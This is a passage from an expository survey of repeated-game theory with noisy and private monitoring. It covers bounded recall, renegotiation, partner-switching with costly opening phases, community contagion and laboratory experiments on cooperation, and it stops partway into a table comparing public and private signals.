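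Limited memory can hurt players who must act alike. Suppose the two partners remember only the last signal, working after a good one and shirking after a bad one. If the signal is good 40% of the time when both shirk, this rule is an equilibrium at any δ of at least 0.91 and gives very patient partners 1.60 each, close to the symmetric maximum of 1.67. If the signal is good only 30% of the time when both shirk, the rule is an equilibrium only at δ = 5/6. More patient partners would rather work during the punishment, because their effort makes a good signal more likely and so restores cooperation sooner.

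In a 2005 example by Cole and Kocherlakota, symmetric players with finite memory, however long, cannot come close to the payoffs they could get with unlimited memory. The signals in the example also fail to distinguish one player's deviations from another's. Hörner and Olszewski's theorem implies that the loss comes from the symmetry, the poor signals or both.

### Slightly different signals

Monitoring is almost public if each player's signal corresponds to some public signal, and a player who sees it is nearly certain that the others have seen the same. For example, suppose two partners each read their own copy of a project report, and when one copy shows a bad signal, the other has a one in a thousand chance of showing a good one. *Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2002) studies such games, and *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public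 monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2006) extends the analysis to richer private signals.

Their main example uses the payoffs of the running example and the strategy of shirking forever after one bad signal. Let the signal again be good 40% of the time when both shirk. Partner 1 sees a bad signal and starts shirking, 99.9% sure that partner 2 is doing the same. He then sees a run of good signals in his copy. Each is one and a half times as likely if partner 2 is still working, since the chance of a good signal is then 60%. After 25 in a row, partner 1 is about 96% sure that partner 2 never saw the bad signal, and at δ = 0.9 he does better to start working again. The strategy requires him to keep shirking, so it isn't an equilibrium.

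Such a run follows a bad signal only about three times in a billion, and a partner who ignored the possibility would lose almost nothing. More accurate copies make the critical run longer and rarer, but never impossible. Permanent punishment is therefore never an exact equilibrium when the copies are imperfect, although it comes very close.

With only two signals, the problem disappears if a good signal is more likely when both partners shirk than when only one does, because a good signal then confirms that the other partner is shirking. Mailath and Morris show that the problem returns if the good signal is split into two signals, one of which is more likely when the other partner works.

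The rule that depends only on the last signal is much safer. If the two copies differ, one partner works and the other shirks for a period. Both then follow the next signal, and they coordinate again unless its copies also differ. Each partner is always nearly certain what the other will do, and at any δ above 0.91 he strictly prefers to follow the rule, so a little doubt doesn't change his choice. Mailath and Morris prove this for every PPE with strict incentives and bounded recall, where the last L signals determine play. They also prove a partial converse. If early signals can affect play forever, a strict PPE with finitely many states stops being an equilibrium in any nearby game whose private signals are rich enough.

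A strategy can still require unbounded recall when each punishment ends after a fixed time. Suppose the partners shirk for three periods after a bad signal and then start again. If all recent signals have been bad, the partners can't tell from them whether they should be working or shirking, because that depends on when the first punishment began. Resetting play on fixed dates avoids this problem. If the partners end any punishment and disregard all earlier signals every hundred periods, they never need more than the last hundred signals.

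In *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*, Mailath and Olszewski (2008) use such dates in games where players see each other's actions. They first show why a simpler plan fails. Two players take turns to defect, and if one defects out of turn, both defect for two more periods before the cycle resumes. If they remember only three periods, one can cooperate during the punishment, and the other then has a reason to cooperate next, because the last three periods will look like the normal cycle. The punishment ends early, so it no longer deters players from defecting out of turn.

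The solution makes the last period of every cycle an announcement. The players take an agreed combination of actions if nobody has deviated, and play the stage-game equilibrium otherwise. The next cycle goes ahead only if everyone took the agreed actions. For at least two players, these differ from the equilibrium actions, so nobody can fake the announcement alone. This version can approximate any payoffs above those of a strict stage-game equilibrium. A more elaborate construction extends the result to payoffs above the pure-action minmax, the lowest payoff that the other players can impose on a player without randomizing.

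The result gives a folk theorem for signals that are both almost public and almost perfect. Mailath and Morris had claimed such a theorem in 2002, but acknowledged in 2006 that they had wrongly described its strategies as having bounded recall.

Hörner and Olszewski also prove a folk theorem for signals that are almost public but may be very noisy about actions, again with a public lottery and many signals. They can't simply apply Mailath and Morris's result, because their players are sometimes indifferent between several actions and so have no strict incentive to take the right one. Mailath and Olszewski point out that this indifference makes the strategies depend on the fine details of the monitoring.

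Players can also stay coordinated by communicating. In *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, 2024), players see private signals and send public messages in every period. Any change of action, and any change of message that affects later play, must lower the player's payoff by at least a fixed amount. McLean and colleagues give conditions under which a folk theorem holds even with this requirement.

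### An uncertain discount factor

At δ = 0.9, the partners can forgive 78% of bad signals and still be just willing to work, but at that rate of forgiveness both would shirk if δ were 0.89. Real partners are unlikely to know δ so precisely, since it may depend on future interest rates or on how long the relationship will last. *Blackwell equilibria in repeated games* therefore studies strategies that form an equilibrium at every discount factor above some threshold. The members of a firm or a political party could all accept such a strategy even if some were more patient than others.

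This requirement mainly restricts randomization. The article illustrates this with the running example's payoffs and a different signal, which is good with probability 0.9 if both partners work, 0.8 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. Very patient partners who don't randomize can get at most 1.00 each in a symmetric equilibrium. If each secretly shirks about 5% of the time, they can get 1.04. Shirking raises the chance of a bad signal by only 0.1 if the other partner works but by 0.7 if he shirks, so one partner's occasional shirking makes the signal more informative about the other's effort.

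A partner will randomize only if he is indifferent between working and shirking. The difference between the two payoffs is a sum of powers of δ, with one term for each period, starting today. It can be zero over a range of discount factors only if every term is zero. But shirking always yields 1 more today, so the partners can't be indifferent at every high δ and can't get the extra 0.04.

Most of the folk theorem survives if pairwise full rank holds at every pure action profile, along with a milder technical condition. Patient players can then sustain almost all payoffs that give each player more than their pure-action minmax or their worst stage-game equilibrium payoff, whichever is lower. They don't need a public lottery, but they lose the harsher punishments that require randomization.

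The proof relies on random restarts like those of Kobayashi and colleagues. If play restarts with probability s each period, players behave as if their discount factor were δ(1−s), so a strategy that works over a range of moderate discount factors can work at all high ones.

For instance, the two partners could shirk forever after one bad signal, except that play restarts with a fixed probability of 30% each period. As δ rises towards 1, the effective discount factor rises only to 0.7. This is just above the 2/3 needed to deter shirking, so the same rule is an equilibrium at every δ from about 0.95 up. At δ = 0.99 it gives each partner 1.63.

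Three-period punishments are also robust to uncertainty about δ. They deter shirking at every δ above about 0.81 and give very patient partners a payoff of 1.54, so not knowing δ exactly lowers the partners' payoffs by about a tenth of a point or less.

Without a public lottery, the players can use the signal to decide when to restart. At fixed times they hold a test phase in which they all take prescribed actions, and the results determine whether they restart. Better results also lead to better continuation payoffs for everyone, so that nobody tries to manipulate the test.

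The requirement rules out far more outcomes when signals are private. In a prisoner's dilemma where the players' signals are independent given their actions, it leaves only permanent defection.

### Slightly private payoffs

Barton (2026), in *(Ab)using Indifference*, argues that people don't act on private information that doesn't affect their own preferences. Many equilibria with private signals violate this principle, because they leave a player exactly indifferent between rewarding and punishing another player, and then assume that the player will do whichever the strategy prescribes.

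Barton's main example is a public goods game. Suppose each unit contributed costs the contributor 1 and gives every player, including the contributor, 0.6, and that δ is 0.95. Each player watches one other player and, for every unit that player falls short, contributes about 0.7 less in the next period. Each unit contributed then has a net cost of 0.4 today and prevents a future loss worth 0.4, so every player is willing to contribute any amount, including the amount the rule prescribes.

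Now suppose each player's benefit per unit varies slightly from period to period, and the others can't see it. A player whose benefit is 0.61 loses 0.39 today on each unit contributed and gives as much as possible, while a player whose benefit is 0.59 loses 0.41 and gives nothing. The contribution doesn't depend on what the player saw in either case, so nobody punishes shortfalls and the reason to contribute disappears.

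Barton proves that this happens generally when private preferences follow a smooth distribution, because exact ties then have probability zero. If players see a noisy public signal and independent private signals, every equilibrium in which their actions don't depend on their private preferences is a perfect public equilibrium (PPE). In a PPE, a player can respond only to public information that the other players' strategies also use. A strategy profile in which both partners switch to shirking after a bad signal meets this condition.

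The result supports the usual focus on PPE but casts doubt on some ways of improving on PPE. Belief-free equilibria, in which a player's strategy is optimal whatever the others have seen, can't sustain cooperation under these conditions. Hörner and Olszewski's communication phases also use indifference, so they may be fragile too. Strategies like Kandori and Obara's secret inspections are less vulnerable, because a player's own past action changes what he infers about the other player. Barton discusses such equilibria informally and leaves a full analysis with noisy signals and private preferences to later work.

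### Agreeing to skip the punishment

After a bad signal in the running example, both partners would gain by agreeing to forget it and start again. But if they always expect to skip the punishment, it doesn't deter them from deviating. The same problem applies to Green and Porter's price wars.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, find that the prospect of renegotiation strictly limits cooperation in many games. A reply, *Renegotiation* (1989), concisely defines their condition. A set of equilibria is weakly renegotiation-proof if it contains every equilibrium that its members can lead to later and none of its members is better for all players than another.

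When actions are visible, the partners can meet this condition by making only the offender suffer. If partner 1 shirks, he works alone in the next period while partner 2 shirks, and then both work again. Partner 2 gets 3 during the punishment instead of 2, so he won't agree to skip it. Partner 1 accepts it because refusing would postpone the return to cooperation. This is an equilibrium for δ of at least 1/3, the same threshold as for permanent punishment.

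Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, show that almost every two-player game has an efficient renegotiation-proof equilibrium when players are patient enough. Guenther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2018), in *A Note on Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, identify an error in Farrell and Maskin's proof of their sufficient conditions and prove the result under slightly stronger ones.

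The definition compares equilibria only with others in the same set, so shirking forever satisfies it, even though both partners would prefer to stop. Other definitions model the negotiation itself. For example, if someone has to propose a restart, the players can deter proposals by expecting play to turn against whoever makes one.

Under noise, partners who always act alike fail the renegotiation test unless they always shirk. Their continuation payoffs are equal to each other, so when two continuations give different payoffs, both partners prefer the same one. Barton proves the same result for any number of players when the signal doesn't depend on who took which action, as with the market price in Green and Porter's cartel. A PPE also rules out what Barton calls atonement, in which a guilty player accepts a worse payoff to restore trust, because public strategies don't depend on a player's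 own past actions.

The partners can pass the test by randomly choosing which of them to treat worse. After a bad signal, a public coin toss picks one partner to work alone while the other shirks. Before the toss, each expects an average payoff of 1 per period of punishment, so about five periods are enough to deter very patient partners from shirking. They can keep the loser working by lengthening his turn after bad signals and shortening it after good ones. The winner prefers the punishment to a fresh start, so he refuses to renegotiate.

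Barton writes that such asymmetric arrangements lose a lot of efficiency. But in the running example, very patient partners still get about 1.67 each, the most any PPE can give them on average. The arrangement is vulnerable if there is a gap between the bad signal and the toss, because both partners would then rather skip the toss. The signal and the toss therefore have to come at the same moment.

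Renegotiation is easier to prevent when signals indicate who deviated. Suppose there are two kinds of failure, each implicating a different partner, and the accused partner settles at once by working alone. The other partner gains from every settlement, so has no reason to waive it. This arrangement is weakly renegotiation-proof, but patient partners might still abandon it because both would do better by keeping a running balance of what they owe each other.

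The exactly efficient equilibria in the 2007 article by Fudenberg and colleagues survive even this kind of renegotiation because all their continuation payoffs lie on a flat part of the efficient frontier.

Two people who share a machine could have such an equilibrium. Suppose the machine is worth 1 per period to whoever uses it alone. The idle user can secretly use it as well, which gains him 0.2 but raises the chance of a breakdown from 10% to 60%. To deter him, he must lose 0.4 in future use after a breakdown, and the active user can receive that amount, so their total stays at 1 per period whatever happens. If the active user can't cause breakdowns on purpose, the two can sustain any division that gives each between 0.36 and 0.64, provided δ is at least about 0.8.

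The two business partners can't do the same with full cooperation, because (2, 2) is a corner of their feasible set. They have to accept some inefficient continuation payoffs, so they will be somewhat tempted to renegotiate.

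## Leaving a partner and starting again

All the punishments described so far work only if the offender stays in the relationship. If a player can cheat and then move to a partner who has never heard of him, what he would lose by starting again deters him from cheating.

### Why strangers can't cooperate at once

*Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2008) studies a large population whose members meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Partners see each other's actions exactly. After each period, either partner can end the relationship, and each then meets a new partner who knows nothing of their past.

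Suppose the payoffs are those of the running example and everyone works from the first day. A player who shirks and leaves gets 3 from each new partner, while honest players get 2. A partner's threat to shirk forever doesn't deter him, because he leaves before it can be carried out. So there is no equilibrium in which everyone cooperates from the start, however patient the players are.

The remedy is to make a new relationship worse than an established one. If new partners both shirk for one period and then work, a cheat who leaves gains 1 today and loses 2 tomorrow, so cheating brings no net gain when δ is at least 1/2. Between fixed partners, the threat of permanent shirking deters cheating when δ is at least 1/3. A longer opening phase lowers the required δ towards 1/3, but honest players also have to go through it with every new partner.

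Several economists reached this conclusion in the 1990s. In *Building Trust* (1996), Datta studies borrowers who can run away with the money, and finds that trust builds slowly even when lenders have nothing to learn about a borrower's character. In *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships* (1996), Kranton describes the low payoffs at the start as a bond that new partners post.

Two new partners have a reason to skip the bond as long as everyone else demands it. Either one would have to pay it in his next relationship if he cheated, so the two could safely cooperate at once. But if every pair reasons this way, nobody pays a bond and nothing deters cheating. Kranton shows that this temptation disappears if new partners are unsure enough how much the other values the future. An impatient partner would cheat immediately, so each pair has its own reason to begin cautiously. Ghosh and Ray (2023)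 reach a similar conclusion in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, which builds on their 1996 work. The caution that protects the two partners also leaves cheats worse off when they leave a relationship and have to start again.

Information about the past can shorten the opening phase. In *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters*, partners who have reached the cooperative phase can write each other a letter. Nobody can verify a letter's contents, but its existence is enough to shorten the opening phase of the next relationship.

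A population can also do better if its members behave differently from one another. In one of Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's examples, mutual cooperation gives each player 55 and mutual defection gives each 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 60, and the cooperator gets −1. Each player survives to the next period with probability 0.95. If everyone defects for one period with each new partner before cooperating, the average payoff is about 50. A population in which nearly nine in ten cooperate at once, and the rest defect for one period first, is also stable and averages about 54. Someone who cheats every new partner gets 60 from those who cooperate at once but nothing from the others, so he does slightly worse than if he had stayed with one partner and cooperated.

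### The cheapest start that works

Berker and Conitzer ask how partners should begin when they have more than two actions. In their example, both players choose among D, C1 and C2. They get 4 each if both play D, 5 each if both play C1, and 8 each if both play C2. A player who plays D gets 11 against C1 and 14 against C2, and the other player gets 0.

The players follow an agreed sequence of actions and restart it with new partners after any deviation. The plan D, C1, then C2 forever pays 4, 5, 8, 8 and so on. The table compares it with other plans for very patient players, who get 8 per round in the long run if they comply:

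| Plan | Total early loss, compared with 8 per round | Best average from cheating repeatedly | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, then C2 | 3 | 11 | No |
| D, then C2 | 4 | 9 | No |
| D, C1, then C2 | 7 | 7.67 | Yes |
| D, D, then C2 | 8 | 7.33 | Yes |
| D, C1, C1, then C2 | 10 | 7.5 | Yes |

Under the plan D, then C2, for example, a cheat gets 4 and then 14 from each partner, an average of 9.

For patient players, a plan that ends in the best joint action is stable if, at every round k,

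(8 − p₀) + (8 − p₁) + … + (8 − pₖ₋₁) > dₖ − 8,

where pᵢ is the payoff from complying in round i and dₖ the most a player can get by deviating in round k. The left side is the loss that a restart would make the player repeat. The right side is what he gains by deviating, measured against the 8 he could have had.

The plan D, C1, then C2 narrowly passes this test. When the players reach C1, they have lost 4, and a player would gain 11 − 8 = 3 by deviating. When they reach C2, they have lost 7, and a player would gain 14 − 8 = 6 by deviating. Because payoffs are whole numbers, 7 is the smallest loss that works. This plan requires a discount factor of at least about 0.897. Less patient players can use D, D, then C2, which loses slightly more but works with a discount factor as low as about 0.823.

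In games with many actions, the start that loses the least can be hard to find. Its total losses must exceed the gain from deviating by as little as possible, which resembles picking coins to reach an exact sum. Berker and Conitzer prove that the problem is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a large family of other difficult problems. They give two exact algorithms that are fast in practice, and an approximation that comes within any chosen percentage of the smallest loss.

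The start with the smallest total loss doesn't always improve steadily. Suppose one action loses the players 5 per round and is safe from the beginning, while another loses them 6 per round and is safe only once they have lost more than 4. The final temptation is 10, so they must lose more than 10 in total. The best start loses them 5 and then 6, for a total of 11. If losses could never rise from one round to the next, they would have to lose 5 three times, for a total of 15.

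Berker and Conitzer remark that the plan also works if the players can't change partners and instead restart it together after a deviation. This closely resembles Fudenberg and Maskin's strategy for two players. Fixed partners can start with cooperation and play the bad rounds only after a deviation, whereas strangers have to start with the bad rounds because a newcomer may have just cheated someone else.

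### What false alarms would cost

In Berker and Conitzer's model, partners see each other's actions perfectly, so honest players go through the opening phase only once. The following illustrative calculation, which is not theirs, adds noise to their game. Suppose that after each round a false alarm sends an honest pair back to the start with probability ε, and that a real deviation always sends a pair back.

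After each restart, the players lose 4 in the first round. If they get through that round without an alarm, they lose 3 in the next. Restarts follow a fraction ε of all rounds, so very patient players average

8 − ε(4 + 3(1−ε)).

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, this is about 7.66 instead of 8.

False alarms also weaken the deterrent, since an honest player may have to start again anyway. A deviation gains 6 and raises the chance of a restart from ε to 1, so the plan is stable only if

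(1−ε)(4 + 3(1−ε)) > 6.

At 5% the left side is 6.51 and the plan holds. It fails once false alarms pass about 10%, and the players then need a longer start:

| False alarms per round | A plan that works | Average payoff of very patient players |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | D, C1, then C2 | 8.00 |
| 5% | D, C1, then C2 | 7.66 |
| 10% | D, C1, then C2 | 7.33 |
| 15% | D twice, then C2 | 6.89 |
| 30% | D three times, then C2 | 5.37 |
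| 39% | D seven times, then C2 | 4.13 |

At 39%, the players spend nearly all their time in the opening phase and get little more than the 4 they would get without cooperating.

A cleverer start wouldn't help much. To deter cheating, a restart must make an honest player lose at least 6/(1−ε), so his loss from false alarms is at least 6ε/(1−ε) per round. When ε is 5%, this minimum is 0.32, and the plan loses 0.34. Like punishments between partners who always act alike, a restart destroys value instead of transferring it.

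This result depends heavily on the assumption that cheating is always detected. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the plan D, C1, then C2 deters cheating only if at least 93% of deviations lead to a restart. In the running example, a partner who shirks produces a bad signal only 40% of the time. With signals that weak, players would have to give up much more payoff at the start, and honest players would have to repeat that start often.

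Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, study the same kind of error in general. As with random restarts between fixed partners, false restarts lower the effective discount factor to δ(1−ε). With payoffs of P for mutual defection, R for mutual cooperation and T for cheating a cooperator, some cooperative plan is stable for patient players only if

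ε < (R − P)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 4, 8 and 14, the limit is 40%, however long the opening phase.

### Plans that treat partners differently

Some pairs do better if they take turns defecting. Fleischmann and colleagues give an example in which the best joint action pays 8 each, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 17 and the cooperator gets 0. After two bad rounds, the partners can alternate and average 8.5. The player whose turn it is to get 0 could gain 1 by defecting, but would then have to go through the bad rounds again.

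The start that sacrifices the least total payoff may also treat the partners unequally. In another example, full cooperation gives each player 99 and cheating gains a player only 1 more, so one bad round at the start is enough to deter cheating. The bad round with the smallest total loss gives one player 5 and the other 50. The partners therefore have to decide who gets the 5, and treating them equally would reduce their combined payoff.

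A player may also want to leave when nobody has deviated, if the plan gives the partners unequal roles. If he gets the better role first, he can leave before his turn in the worse one and do the same with the next partner. Fleischmann and colleagues therefore require that neither player ever gains by leaving.

Patient partners can reach a long-run arrangement if there is a pair of actions from which neither player could get as much as his long-run average, even by deviating. They can use those actions, repeated for long enough, as the opening phase. If every pair of actions lets at least one player get more than his long-run average by deviating, the arrangement is impossible, because some player would always deviate in the first round and then leave for a new partner.

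When two players minmax each other with fixed actions, neither can get more than the minmax payoff by deviating. Mutual minmaxing is therefore a suitable opening phase for any arrangement that gives both players more than their minmax payoffs. The option to leave doesn't shrink the set of long-run payoffs that patient players can reach in this way, but they must go through the punishment at the start, before anyone has deviated.

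### Which start a population learns

An efficient plan is useful only if people adopt it. Russell and colleagues model a large population in which each member plays a fixed sequence of actions, then repeats the last action forever. A sequence becomes more common if it earns more than the average and less common otherwise.

With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for cheating and 0 for being cheated, stable cooperation requires at least two rounds of defection at the start. Of the possible sequences of seven actions, 17 are stable for patient players. In one, the players defect forever, and the other 16 end in cooperation. In the best of these, the players cooperate from the third round on.

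In simulations from 100,000 random starting mixes, the population often settled on a sequence with a longer opening phase than necessary. A player who is ready to cooperate in the third round does badly while many others are still defecting, because they exploit him and the pair has to start again. The best sequence becomes less likely to win as sequences get longer, since there are more ways to defect against it.

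Longer sequences help the population avoid permanent defection. For very patient players, the share of starting mixes that end in it shrinks to zero as sequences get longer. False restarts remove this guarantee, and at an error rate of 5%, Russell and colleagues' formula still allows a share of up to about 3%, however long the sequences are.

Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, compared simulated populations with and without the option to leave a partner. Averaged over a range of benefits from cooperation and chances of meeting again, cooperation was 42% higher when players could leave, though the figure depends on the range chosen. Cooperators stayed together and left defectors, so defectors mostly met one another. Populations with the option to leave also escaped universal defection faster. The simulated players never made mistakes, so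 the result doesn't show whether leaving would still help if cooperators sometimes left each other by accident.

### Punishment that spreads through a community

Players can also punish a cheat they cannot identify. Suppose N players form new pairs at random every period, and each sees only what his current partner does, not who the partner is. Kandori showed in 1992 that they can still sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma through contagion, in which each player cooperates until someone defects against him and then defects against everybody.

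After a single defection, the number of defectors nearly doubles each period at first. In a population of a thousand, about six in ten players are defecting after ten periods, so a patient player doesn't want to defect first. Wolitzky notes that the required patience grows only with the logarithm of the population size, N, so the threat works in quite large groups. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara point out that it fails in their infinite population, because one player's defection never spreads to a noticeable share of the players.

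The threatened punishment is so severe that players don't want to carry it out, which weakens the threat. A patient player who meets the first defector is supposed to start defecting too, but he may prefer to keep cooperating for a while to slow the spread of defection.

In 1994, Ellison solved this problem with a public lottery that periodically restarts cooperation across the whole community, regardless of past play. The restarts should be just frequent enough that a player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when everyone else cooperates. Once someone else is defecting, the punishment is already spreading, so cooperating does less to prevent it and players strictly prefer to defect too.

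Ellison's restart, which ends a punishment as Green and Porter's does, also lets the community recover from mistakes. Without it, one accidental defection would eventually end all cooperation. Ellison supposed that each player is forced to defect with a small probability in every period, and proved that payoffs approach those of full cooperation if players are very patient and errors are rare enough. Punishments last a limited time on average, however patient players are, so rare errors reduce payoffs only slightly.

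Wolitzky stresses that this result assumes a fixed population size as errors become rare. If each of a thousand players defects by accident once in 10,000 periods, someone does so in nearly one period in ten, and the community may spend much of its time punishing. A few members who always defect also cause serious trouble. Wolitzky therefore doubts that completely anonymous cooperation is realistic in very large populations. Strangers cooperate on platforms such as Uber and Airbnb, but they can see some of each other's past behavior there.

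## Laboratory experiments with noisy signals

The folk theorems do not show whether real people would find the strategies that sustain cooperation. In a laboratory, experimenters can set the noise and record every choice, including those the other player never sees.

### Imitating an endless game

No session can last forever, so experimenters end each game at random. After every round, the game continues with a probability that the participants know, which serves as the discount factor. At δ = 0.9, a game lasts ten rounds on average. When a game ends, a computer pairs everyone with a new partner for the next one. Participants learn over the several games in a session, so researchers often concentrate on the later ones.

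This method is hard to use when δ is close to 1, because a single game at δ = 0.999 would last a thousand rounds on average. Most of the experiments below use a δ between 0.74 and 0.9, so they test equilibria for moderately patient players and provide little evidence about what happens as δ approaches 1.

### When the signal becomes noisier

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, recruited 240 students at Ohio State University for a repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.9. Each player got 25 points if both cooperated and 16 if both defected. A player who defected alone got 28, and the partner got 15. Both players then saw the same number, which was random noise added to 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had, and 16 if neither had. Like the price in Green and Porter's cartel model, this number did not reveal which player had defected. Participants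 learned their earnings only after the game had ended, so they could not infer anything more from them during play.

The experiment had four noise levels and two controls. In one control, players saw no signal at all. In the other, they saw actions exactly but met a new partner every round. The payoffs below are on a scale from 0 for mutual defection to 1 for full cooperation:

| Standard deviation of the noise | How many times likelier a very low signal is if one player defects | Highest symmetric equilibrium payoff | Payoff achieved |
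|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Certain proof | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 1.4 | 7.4 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 5.7 | 1.6 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 14.1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.47 |
| No signal | – | 0 | 0.27 |
| New partner every round | – | 0 | 0.42 |

The third column uses the same formula as the partnership's loss, dividing the gain from defecting by one less than the likelihood ratio. Defecting gains 3 of the 9 points at stake, or a third. With a standard deviation of 5.7, the loss is 0.33/0.65, or about 0.51. With a standard deviation of 14.1, it would be 1.5, which is more than cooperation is worth.

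Payoffs fell with each increase in noise, as the theory predicts, and every difference among the four noise levels was statistically significant. The groups were almost alike at first but had diverged by the third game. In the last game, 85% of participants began by cooperating in the three versions where a symmetric equilibrium can support cooperation, compared with 41% in the other three.

### Payoffs above the maximum

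Participants earned less than the highest symmetric equilibrium payoff when noise was low, but more than it when noise was high. The higher earnings should not be possible if participants were playing a symmetric equilibrium.

The maximum assumes that both players always act alike. They could take turns defecting, which would give each an average of 21.5 points, or 0.61 on the scale. Aoyagi and Fréchette don't calculate this case, but the score method used to prove the folk theorem implies that very patient players could get close to 0.61 this way, even at the highest finite noise level. The observed 0.47 therefore doesn't by itself contradict the theory of public equilibria.

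The other results are harder to explain as equilibrium play. With a standard deviation of 5.7, participants earned 0.70, but no perfect public equilibrium of that game gives an average above 0.61 at any discount factor. In the two controls, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, symmetric or not, yet participants earned 0.27 and 0.42.

Aoyagi and Fréchette suggest that people make mistakes. A mistaken defection sets off punishment and lowers payoffs when noise is low and cooperation is the norm. When noise is high and defection is the norm, a mistake is usually an act of cooperation, which raises payoffs. The design of the game probably matters too, since the experimenters chose payoffs that favour cooperation. In two earlier experiments with different payoffs, cooperation between strangers fell to about 5% or less.

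The theory correctly predicted the effect of more noise but predicted the level of cooperation poorly. The bound is a theorem that no experiment can refute, so the fault lies in the assumption that participants are in an equilibrium and care only about their own points.

### Inferring strategies from choices

A strategy is a plan for every possible history, but an experimenter sees only the choices along one history per game. Aoyagi and Fréchette assumed that players, with occasional errors, switch between cooperating and punishing when the signal crosses certain thresholds, and they estimated those thresholds. They allowed separate thresholds for starting and ending a punishment, and let both depend on the player's own last action.

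In the simplest version, a player cooperates if the latest signal is above a single threshold and defects otherwise, so a punishment lasts until the next good signal. This version fitted as well as the general one at every noise level except 5.7. At the highest noise level, choosing at random fitted about as well. The shortest version of Green and Porter's price war, in which players punish for exactly one round and then resume cooperation whatever the signal, fitted poorly.

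Rules that depend only on the latest signal are among those that still work when the players' signals differ slightly. But in this game, no single-threshold rule is an equilibrium when the standard deviation exceeds about 4.8. That may be why such a rule fitted participants' behavior badly at 5.7, although they still cooperated a good deal.

Later experiments mostly use a method that Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in 2011. The researchers list candidate strategies and assume that each participant follows one of them, with some chance of error at each choice. They then find the mixture of strategies that makes the recorded choices most likely. A few dozen choices can be enough to classify a participant. Suppose the error rate is 10% and a participant made 30 choices. If 28 of them match one strategy and 20 match another, the choices are 9⁸, or about 43 million, times as likely under the first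 strategy.

The method can find only strategies on the list, and it can't distinguish between strategies that would have produced the same choices. If two players cooperate in every round, their choices don't show how they would have punished a defection. Noise helps because false alarms force players to react to apparent defections.

### Waiting before punishing

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested the method for estimating strategies on simulated players. It identified the players' strategies well, though it may miss any that fewer than 5% of participants use. Their experiment had 384 participants and a continuation probability of 7/8. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner between 3 and 8. The computer reversed each intended move with a fixed probability. Both players saw the moves actually made, so they knew who had defected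 but not whether the partner had meant to.

With a reversal rate of 1/8, participants cooperated 32% of the time when the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, a ratio at which permanent defection is the only equilibrium. When the benefit was at least twice the cost, they cooperated between 49% and 61% of the time.

Players are lenient if they don't punish the first defection, and forgiving if they return to cooperation after punishing. The table gives the results for a benefit of four times the cost:

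| Chance of reversal | Cooperation | Cooperated after partner's first defection | Resumed cooperation after punishing | Lenient strategies | Forgiving strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% | 40% | 53% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% | 82% | 78% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% | 63% | 57% |

Noise made people slower to punish, and many said afterwards that they had thought the first defection was an accident. Fudenberg and colleagues were surprised that people were more lenient at the lower of the two error rates, and they did not explain why.

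Players commonly defected only after their partner had defected two or three times in a row. Others tolerated one or two bad rounds and then defected for good. The candidate strategies included a timed reset, in which a player responds to any defection with two rounds of defection and then cooperates again regardless of what happened in between. Its estimated share was zero in all six treatments. Players did end punishments, but they tended to wait for a sign that their partner was cooperating.

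The share of permanent punishment is uncertain because games lasted only about eight rounds, too few to distinguish a punishment of four or five rounds from an endless one. The researchers therefore counted any punishment longer than two rounds as permanent.

With a benefit of four times the cost and a reversal rate of 1/8, a lenient player who waited for two defections in a row before retaliating could expect to earn about 40% more than one who always defected. Yet 23% of participants always defected. Fudenberg and colleagues think these participants had little chance to learn that leniency earned more, since many of them almost never tried cooperating. Their evidence also suggests that leniency was mainly strategic, since generosity in a later task, where participants divided money with a stranger, didn't predict who was lenient.

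Punishing only after two defections in a row is not an equilibrium if everyone does it, because a player can defect every other round without being punished. Defecting first and then following this lenient rule would have earned slightly more than any strategy participants commonly used, but almost nobody did this. The mix of strategies participants used was therefore not an equilibrium, although it rewarded cooperation.

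Noise can turn a lenient strategy into an equilibrium. Suppose players defect forever after two consecutive rounds with a defection. Without errors, a player could defect once without punishment. Errors make this risky, because an accidental defection in the next round would end cooperation. At the highest benefit, the strategy is an equilibrium only if the error rate is between about 3% and 28%.

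FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one repeat of the experiment, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, as successful.

In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2011) let group members pay to punish one another in a long game with a known end. When members saw contributions exactly, harsher punishments raised average earnings net of punishment costs. When they saw noisy signals, a punishment option of ordinary severity lowered average net earnings compared with having no punishment option.

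### Public and private signals compared

The two experiments with a prisoner's dilemma differ in so many ways that the effect of the signal alone is hard to isolate. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, kept expected payoffs and δ = 0.9 fixed and varied only what players saw. Under perfect monitoring, they saw each other's actions. In the other two versions, a separate signal of each player's action was wrong 10% of the time. Both players saw both signals under public monitoring, while under private monitoring each saw only the signal about the partner. The first four rows below describe choices, and the last two are estimated shares of strategies:

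| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
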